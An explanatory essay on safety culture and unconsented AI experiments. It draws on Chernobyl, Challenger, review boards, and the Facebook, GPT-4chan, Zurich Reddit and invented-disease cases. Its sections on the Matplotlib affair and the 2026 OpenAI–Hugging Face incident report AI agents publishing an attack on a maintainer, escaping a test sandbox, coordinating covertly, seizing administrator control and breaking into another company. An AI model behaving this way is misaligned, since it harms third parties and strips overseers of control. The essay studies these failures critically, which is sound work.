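# Unsupervised experiments and disregard for consequences in the safety culture of AI research

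## How can an AI experiment harm people outside the lab?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is largely experimental. Researchers cannot work out on paper what a new model will do, so they build it, run it and observe the result. Most of these experiments affect only the people who run them, but some affect third parties, meaning people or organisations that neither run the experiment nor agreed to it. How well third parties fare depends partly on law and partly on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with speed or cost.

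In a small case from February 2026, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task on its own) submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, and the agent wrote and published an article attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, he described the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and apologised, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the affair a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help, and denied having ordered the article or read it before it appeared.

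### Three routes to third parties

That operator was a private individual. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, run experiments with much larger possible effects, and they do so throughout a model's life. That life begins with a training run, the long computation in which a model learns by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. During and after training, researchers run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Training and evaluation usually happen in a test environment, a computer system that its builders intend to isolate from the outside world. Some of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model cause harm. The company's own staff may then use the model in their work, which is called internal deployment. This often happens before public release, or instead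 of it. At release, the company usually publishes a system card, its safety report on the model. Many labs also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

An experiment can reach people outside the lab well before release, sometimes because someone designed it to.

People can be the subjects of an experiment without knowing it. A researcher studying how people respond to AI has a reason not to tell them, since people who know they are in a study may behave differently. Hidden tests on members of an online forum are one example. The Matplotlib affair is a looser one, in which the operator wanted to see how an agent would do on real projects and the maintainers of those projects supplied the reactions. Such experiments wrong people even when they do no visible damage, because someone else has decided that they will take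 part.

Researchers who want only to measure an agent's skill can harm a third party if the test environment is less isolated than they believe, because the agent may then act on somebody else's computer. The owner has to detect the intrusion, repair the damage and find out what the agent saw, often without knowing at first that an experiment caused it. Agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face this way in July 2026.

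An experiment can also affect people outside the lab when a company releases the resulting model. Release is partly an experiment, because no evaluation covers everything that millions of users will try. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can restrict it or switch it off, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere, and the company cannot recall every copy.

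These differences affect how much evidence a lab should have before it proceeds. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) borrows a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering that the evidence for a safety claim should be more stringent the more severe and irreversible the possible failure. On that principle, modest evidence could justify running a test that the lab can halt within seconds, but the lab would need far more before publishing a model's weights.

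### Why private caution falls short

A lab that takes care only in proportion to its own losses will still run experiments that do more harm than good overall. Suppose an experiment brings a gain of 1 to the lab and 2 to everyone else, but has an expected harm of 10. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of damage worth 1,000 comes to 10. The lab bears 5% of that harm, for instance through lost customers or legal claims, and third parties bear the rest. The lab therefore runs the experiment because its gain of 1 exceeds its expected loss of 0.5, even though the total expected harm of 10 exceeds the total gain of 3.

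| | Gain | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 |
| Society as a whole | 3 | 10 | −7 |

The lab has a net gain of 0.5, while society has a net loss of 7. This can happen even if nobody at the lab is reckless or mistaken. Because the lab bears only 5% of the harm, it has a reason to stop only when the expected harm exceeds 20, whereas society has a reason to stop once it exceeds 3. The lab would therefore run any experiment with an expected harm between 3 and 20, even though society would be better off without it.

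The same gap weakens a lab's incentive to buy safeguards. Suppose the lab can spend 0.5 on a better test environment that cuts the expected harm from 10 to 2. Society would then gain 0.5 from the experiment instead of losing 7. But the lab's own gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, because the safeguard costs more than the 0.4 the lab saves on its share of the harm. A lab that looks only at its own accounts will therefore decline the safeguard, even though it would make the experiment worthwhile for society.

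Labs can fairly reply that the benefits of research also go mostly to outsiders. If everyone else gained 20 from the experiment and the lab had to bear 15% of the harm, the lab would lose 0.5 and abandon a project worth 11 to society. Raising a lab's share of the harm can therefore make it too cautious. These figures are all invented. For real experiments, the expected harm is seldom known even roughly, and much of the disagreement between labs and their critics is about its size. But the example does show that "the company would suffer too" is a weak assurance, because the company's decision depends on how much of the harm it would suffer.

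### Safety culture and the Chernobyl test

Where a lab's incentives do not protect outsiders, their safety depends heavily on what its staff treat as normal and whose objections count. This is usually called safety culture, a term that came from the nuclear industry after an experiment went wrong at Chernobyl. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a "nuclear safety culture" in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

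The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power essential equipment in a blackout until the diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists, not nuclear ones, initiated the test and supplied the procedure. According to an IAEA report, people seem to have given less attention to the test's dangers because they presumed it was purely electrical and could not affect the reactor. The accident killed 31 plant and emergency workers, by that report's count, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. An AI evaluation that looks for dangerous abilities also has a good purpose, but that purpose does not protect people outside the lab if the evaluation goes wrong.

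The advisory group gave a full definition five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA has since broadened the definition. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

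Two further points in the IAEA's 1991 text explain why safety culture is harder to apply than it looks. Good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically, so a completed checklist proves little. The advisory group also expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already". Because attitudes are invisible, the group proposed to judge them by their tangible results, such as whether the stated policy lets safety override production schedules or whether safety staff report to senior management.

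The 1986 report on Chernobyl relied on a Soviet account that put nearly all the blame on the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted much of that blame to the reactor's design and to the regulators. The operators had supposedly broken a rule against running the reactor at low power, but it turned out that no such rule existed. Staff at another plant had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could speed it up at first. The chief design engineer passed on the finding and promised design changes but never made them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would not arise. The advisory group concluded that safety culture was deficient throughout Soviet reactor design, operation and regulation.

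Bad design and the operators' conduct both contributed to the accident. In 1992 the IAEA withdrew several of its accusations against the operators, but it still held that they had violated rules, and it criticized most harshly the unapproved changes they made to the test. Some later writers have taken this correction too far. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that the investigation found no deviation from procedure by the operators.

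### How warnings become normal

The rod defect was a known warning that people learned to live with. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. When a departure from a standard causes no disaster, the organisation comes to treat it as acceptable.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, the American space agency. Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly gambled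 with lives, but she concluded from the records that they had not. NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently.

The problem developed over years of flights that ended safely. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes several ways in which engineers came to discount the signs of danger. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damaged seals would be followed by one with little or no damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, because damage appeared so often that it seemed to confirm that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the seals did not threaten the flight, and engineers judged new damage by what they had accepted on the previous flight.

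A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. If every flight had carried an independent 4% risk of destruction, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been about 38%.

Pressure to save time and money, and the way NASA organised its reviews, also contributed to the accident. Vaughan notes that NASA did ground the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not accept the delay and expense of thoroughly analysing an ambiguous one. The review before each launch did not correct the error because the senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for information and so approved what the engineers had already accepted. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more lives. Pieces of foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years, and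 the agency had come to regard that as normal too.

Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in AI development, including rapid product cycles and safety reviewers without veto power. They argue by analogy and give examples, but do not measure how often AI labs behave this way. The analogy is still plausible, because models often misbehave in testing, mostly without consequence, so a serious warning is easy to mistake for one more oddity.

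Hindsight makes the idea of normalized deviance too easy to apply. Every lab has to tolerate some anomalies to run experiments at all, and after an accident any of them can look like normalized deviance. A fairer test is whether the lab said in advance what result would make it stop, and stopped when it got that result. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive.

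### What "unsupervised" means

Critics often call risky AI experiments unsupervised. (This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which is training on unlabelled data.) They can mean that nobody approved the experiment beforehand, that nobody watched it while it ran, or that nobody had the authority to stop it. The Chernobyl test was deficient in all three respects.

The IAEA reported in 1986 that station staff authorised the test without the required formal consent from the plant's safety technology group. There were people in the control room throughout, but they could not see the most important figure, the reactor's safety margin. A computer some 50 metres from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it each time and became unreliable during the test. The IAEA thought it likely that the operator did not know the margin at the critical time.

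An experiment also needs someone with the authority to stop it. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts. When the staff could not reach it, they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200. The IAEA held that a test should stop at such a point until someone has properly evaluated the change. Its advisory group had already recommended in 1986 that one senior member of a plant's operating staff have complete authority and responsibility for safety.

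An experiment can have one kind of supervision and lack the others. A committee can approve an experiment that nobody then monitors, and a team can monitor an agent closely when no one present has the authority to switch it off. Someone who has that authority may also not use it. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could presumably have shut it down at any time. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator kept it running for six days after the article appeared and did not explain why.

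## Who must approve an experiment on people who did not agree to it?

A university researcher in the United States who wants to experiment on people usually needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects. A company or a private individual can often run the same experiment without asking anyone. The difference comes mainly from the Common Rule, a federal policy that appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Protection of Human Subjects*.

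### What a review board can do

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in reviewing a project. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. Researchers need the board's approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger to subjects. The board can also send someone to observe the research and can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

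An IRB is meant to provide the prior approval, observation and authority to stop that the Chernobyl test lacked, but its observation can be limited. The board must re-review riskier studies only once a year, and many low-risk studies need no further review. That schedule suits a survey better than an AI agent, which can do a lot of damage within hours.

Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It must also find that the researchers will obtain informed consent, meaning the agreement of people who know what the study involves. A board can waive consent only if the research carries no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers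 must also tell the subjects about the study afterwards.

### Where the board's remit ends

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it does not normally apply when a company pays for a study of its own users. Many universities choose to apply the rule to all their research, and some states go further than federal law. Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to privately funded studies.

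The rule also covers only "research", which means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that tests a new version of a chatbot on some of its customers, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025, can call this product development, even though the customers' experience may be the same as it would be in a research study.

The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with the person, manipulating the person's surroundings or using identifiable private information. People who are harmed by an experiment but not studied in it are not subjects. If an agent breaks into a company's server during an evaluation, the researchers are collecting information about the agent. The company is not a living individual, and repairing the damage does not make its staff subjects. Institutions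 must report unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but only in studies that the rule already covers.

A study that only analyses identifiable information already available to the public is exempt. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers it examined used a term such as "institutional review board", though some of the others may have had approval without reporting it.

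A final limit is that, under section 46.111(a)(2) of the rule, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among a study's risks. They may, however, count the importance of that knowledge in the study's favour. Suppose a researcher wants to discover how to make automated accounts more persuasive. The board can weigh the distress of the people the researcher deceives against the value of the discovery to people who defend against propaganda, but it should not consider what a propagandist could do with the published method.

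Without this restriction, board members could block a study of policing or immigration because they disliked the policies its results might support. But the restriction fits AI research badly, because the greatest danger often comes from what people later do with the result.

### Four experiments and their reviewers

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. It showed one group fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, about one fewer per thousand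 words, and slightly more negative ones.

Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its IRB did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data and the academics had worked only with the results. The journal later attached an expression of concern about consent to the paper, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. So academics could help publish an experiment that they probably could not have run at their own university without a review.

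The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. This is a weak defence, because users who accepted the policy were not told about the experiment or given a chance to decline it. The tiny average effect is a better defence, but it is little evidence of how the experiment affected vulnerable people. The nearly 700,000 users must have included many with depression, and the paper did not examine them separately. Kramer apologised and conceded that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook also eventually admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way. The company announced an internal review process later in 2014.

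Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had no employer's reputation to consider when he released a bot in 2022 on 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for extremist posts. He further trained an openly available model, GPT-J, on about three and a half years of posts from the forum's politics board. He then let the new model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board without revealing that it was a bot. By his account, it made about 15,000 posts in the first 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's traffic, and around 30,000 in all. He also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where others could download them.

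No ethics board reviewed the experiment, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who works on AI safety, said that none would have approved it. Kilcher told The Verge that it was a prank and did little harm, because users of the message board expect bots and foul language. He had a point about the regular users, but his argument does not cover the groups that the posts insulted, or anyone who might suffer if others used the model elsewhere. More than 300 people signed a letter condemning the deployment. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled it, but people had already downloaded copies.

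### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee did see the third experiment in advance. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with posters without telling them. The Decoder reported that these accounts posted 1,783 comments.

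The forum's members learned of this in April 2025, when their moderators published *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers described their design in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They commented on 1,061 posts and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" treatment, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and picked one, and a team member checked the comments for harmful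 content.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with humans has several weaknesses. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061, and posters who deleted their posts may have differed from those who did not. The human figure came from ordinary activity on the forum, where people choose which posts to answer. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticises the study for not controlling for other bots or the forum's reward system. Because no treatment varied the invented life stories, nobody can tell how much of the success came from good arguments and how much from false claims, such as having survived rape.

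The comparison among the AI treatments is sounder because the researchers assigned those at random. In that comparison, profiling people from their posting history, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

According to Swissinfo, the faculty's ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rules. They were free to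 ignore the advice because, the spokesperson said, the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding". The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

Swiss law probably explains why the committee could only advise. The Human Research Act covers studies of human disease or of the structure and function of the human body, according to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). Whether the act applies depends on a study's aim, not its method. On that reading, an experiment on political opinions would normally fall outside the act, even if it upset people more than a blood test would.

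According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers also changed the experiment after the committee had seen it, switching from arguments based on people's values to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Under the Common Rule, they would have needed approval first. 404 Media reported that they also told the profiling model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy and that the users had given informed consent, though the users had not.

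It is unclear who was supervising the study while it ran. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. But the faculty's ethics commission told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator. Unless these were two different people, the university disclaimed responsibility for someone it was also disciplining. Zurich's data protection commissioner first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

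The faculty commission at first opposed suppressing the results, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. After the public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the committee promised stricter reviews and advance contact with online communities. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). This qualifies the researchers' warning about undetectable bots, because they had evidence that users did not complain of AI, but the platform was catching accounts that users had missed.

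### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg set out to deceive chatbots instead of people. In 2024 they invented bixonimania, an eye condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes soreness and dark eyelids. They mentioned it in a blog post and put two fake papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not yet been peer-reviewed. They wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat the misinformation as medical advice.

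Soon afterwards, in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a real but relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. Some of the chatbots mentioned the disease when asked about discoloured eyelids.

Under the Common Rule's definition, an experiment like this has no human subjects for an IRB to protect, because the researchers are collecting information about software. However, people do ask chatbots for advice about sore eyes.

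The team relied on a different safeguard, which was to make the papers absurd. The lead author's university did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at "Starfleet Academy" for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Any attentive reader should have noticed, but a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the fakes. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026. Chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2026, and several improved only after *Nature* reported on the experiment that April.

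### Would disclosure have spoiled the result?

The Zurich researchers told the moderators that revealing the use of AI would have made their study "unfeasible". This is the most common defence of a hidden experiment, and it has some merit, because people who know that a comment comes from a machine may read it differently. The researchers also objected that earlier studies had relied on paid participants who knew someone was observing them.

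But the defence justifies less secrecy than the researchers practised. Telling the posters would have spoiled the measurement, but the researchers could have told the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators say they would have refused, but a refusal would have ended the study without biasing its result, so wanting to avoid one is not a scientific reason for secrecy. The researchers could also have hidden that a machine was writing without having it pose as a rape survivor.

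Researchers can also tell people that a study may mislead them before asking them to join. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts certain brief and harmless experiments from the Common Rule, but an experiment that deceives its subjects qualifies only if they agreed in advance to be misled.

Some studies suggest that researchers can learn a lot about AI persuasion without secretly experimenting on a forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

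Telling people that they are talking to AI does not remove its persuasive effect either. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments whose participants knew this in advance. Partisan chatbots still moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. In follow-ups, about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States.

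Neither design reproduces a forum where people believe they are arguing with other people, so these studies leave the Zurich team's question open. But impracticability is only one of the conditions for waiving consent under the Common Rule. The researchers would also have had to show that the risk was minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life. They could have argued that people on Reddit already encounter liars and bots. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes a reply in which they argued that the study was low-risk and that its potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks".

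Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected that assessment in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). She said that manipulating an online community by deception and without consent is not low-risk, and pointed to the members' reactions as evidence of harm. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, and that researchers owe them information about the risks even when those are low.

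Comparing the risks with those of daily life also leaves out harm to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Ten teams could each run such an experiment with little added risk to any one poster, yet together make the forum useless. A board that reviews one study and its subjects at a time will have trouble accounting for this harm.

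Facebook needed secrecy less than the Zurich team did. It could have asked users to join a panel for unspecified experiments on their feeds. Volunteers might have differed from other users, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could have recruited a very large panel. It could also have told all 689,003 people about the experiment after the week was over, when telling them could no longer affect the results.

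Kilcher had not defined a measurement that depended on the deception, so he could hardly claim that disclosure would have ruined one. His main quantitative finding, that GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-J on a test of truthful answers, did not require posting anything on 4chan.

The Gothenburg team had the best case for secrecy. If it had announced the hoax, chatbots could have found the announcement and reported that the disease was fake. A closed test, with the fake papers fed directly to a model, would have shown whether the model treated the disease as real, but not whether commercial chatbots would pick up the papers from the open web. However, the team could have had its basic answer in the first month. Continuing the hoax showed that it could enter a medical journal, but also exposed more people to false advice. A public end date, fixed in advance, would have limited that exposure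 and still allowed the main test.

### Attempts to review harm to society

Research that could damage a forum, or harm people who were never its subjects, needs a different kind of review. Computer security researchers faced this problem early, because studying a network of hijacked computers can involve handling machines that belong to thousands of strangers. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security published an ethical framework for such work, the *Menlo Report*, by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally.

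The *Menlo Report* keeps the three principles behind the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (which includes weighing harms against benefits) and justice. It adds respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for the results. More importantly, it says researchers should identify everyone the work might affect, including the owners of computers and networks, whether or not those people meet the definition of a human subject. By that standard, researchers should consider the owner of any server that an agent might enter, and any forum whose rules they intend to break, before an evaluation begins.

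Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. The university's institutional review board decided that this was not human research. The maintainers, who had spent their time reviewing the code, disagreed, and in 2021 they banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers withdrew their paper. If the board had asked whose time the experiment would take, it could have spotted the problem beforehand.

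The *Menlo Report* never became binding regulation. Its influence has come through security conferences, which can refuse to publish a paper. By 2025 USENIX Security, a leading conference, required authors to discuss the ethics of their work in every submission. This gives researchers a reason to consider the people their experiments affect, but no committee has to approve an experiment before it starts.

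Stanford University tried to intervene earlier, at the funding stage. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes the scheme. Grant applicants write a statement on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, and the university does not release the money until the process is complete. The panel can discuss the long-range effects that an IRB should leave aside.

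In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a Stanford AI grant programme. The issues it raised most often included harm to minorities and dual use, meaning that research can serve harmful as well as good purposes. In a survey afterwards, all the respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% is encouraging but imprecise, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, which suggests only about 26 respondents. It is also based on the researchers' own impressions, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group to show whether the projects became safer.

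Stanford later extended the review to grant programmes outside AI. The review depends on programmes choosing to take part and on researchers needing their money, so a panel has no grant to withhold from a frontier lab that pays for its own experiments.

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, reviewed the ethics of research when papers were submitted for publication. In 2020 they required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and they let reviewers refer troubling papers to ethics specialists. The specialists gave advice, and the conference's programme chairs made the final decision. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, which was still compulsory in 2025. It asked about possible harm to society and whether studies of human participants had IRB approval. Authors could answer "no" and explain why.

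Conference review can deter researchers who plan to publish, and it applies to researchers whom no IRB covers, including company employees. But it usually happens after the experiment is over. The Zurich researchers would have faced it only after they finished arguing with the posters, and a company that reports its tests in a system card does not have to go through it at all.

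## How did OpenAI's security tests end in an attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company whose site had hosted GPT-4chan. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but staff had seen signs of trouble over the previous six weeks and had twice let the tests go on, first by advising that a run need not stop and later by restarting the tests after agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems.

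The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI thinks the agents' persistence on such tasks was one cause of the attack.

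An experimental model that only a few researchers used did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, played a smaller part.

### What staff saw and decided

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

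On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were passing messages to one another, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its account of that day.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

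Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and stayed there until 13 July.

The restart looks like the worst of these decisions. By then OpenAI had clear evidence that agents could take control of a system they were only supposed to use. The repairs closed particular gaps, but the agents were still just as able and as likely to look for new ones, and ExploitGym required them to use that ability.

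OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or did not understand what that meant. This helps explain the restart, but it does not excuse the company as a whole, because one team had seen the messages in May and responders had seen them again on 27 June, eight days before the leaders had to deal with the outage.

The delay also affected the experimental model, which OpenAI was still training while agents had this unintended access. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Stopping earlier might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a more secure test environment.

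### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one. They also took passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

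Hugging Face's customers seem to have lost little. The only customer-facing data the agents compromised were test solutions in five datasets, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The attack could have been much worse, because many developers build on models they download from Hugging Face. An intruder who altered those models could have harmed people who had never heard of the company. One agent did change a private repository of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the live service.

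By 28 July, OpenAI had found that the agents had used four accounts at four other online services during the attack. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. That figure does not measure what the attack cost his company, and nobody has published a reliable total.

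OpenAI was also a victim. After Hugging Face shut them out, the agents continued attacking OpenAI's own research network, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI therefore had its own good reasons to prevent the incident, but they had not been enough to make it stop the tests.

### Who discovered the attack?

OpenAI and the state of California have described the discovery differently. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and a fuller one in the August technical report. California gave its version when it sued the company in November, in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

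| Account | How OpenAI found out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" |
| OpenAI, 26 August | A tool flagged suspicious activity on 19 July; OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and then made the connection |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI "claims" it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later |

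The detailed chronology largely reconciles them. Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI evidently did not suspect that its own agents were the attackers.

The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's research network. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found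 the name of an OpenAI server.

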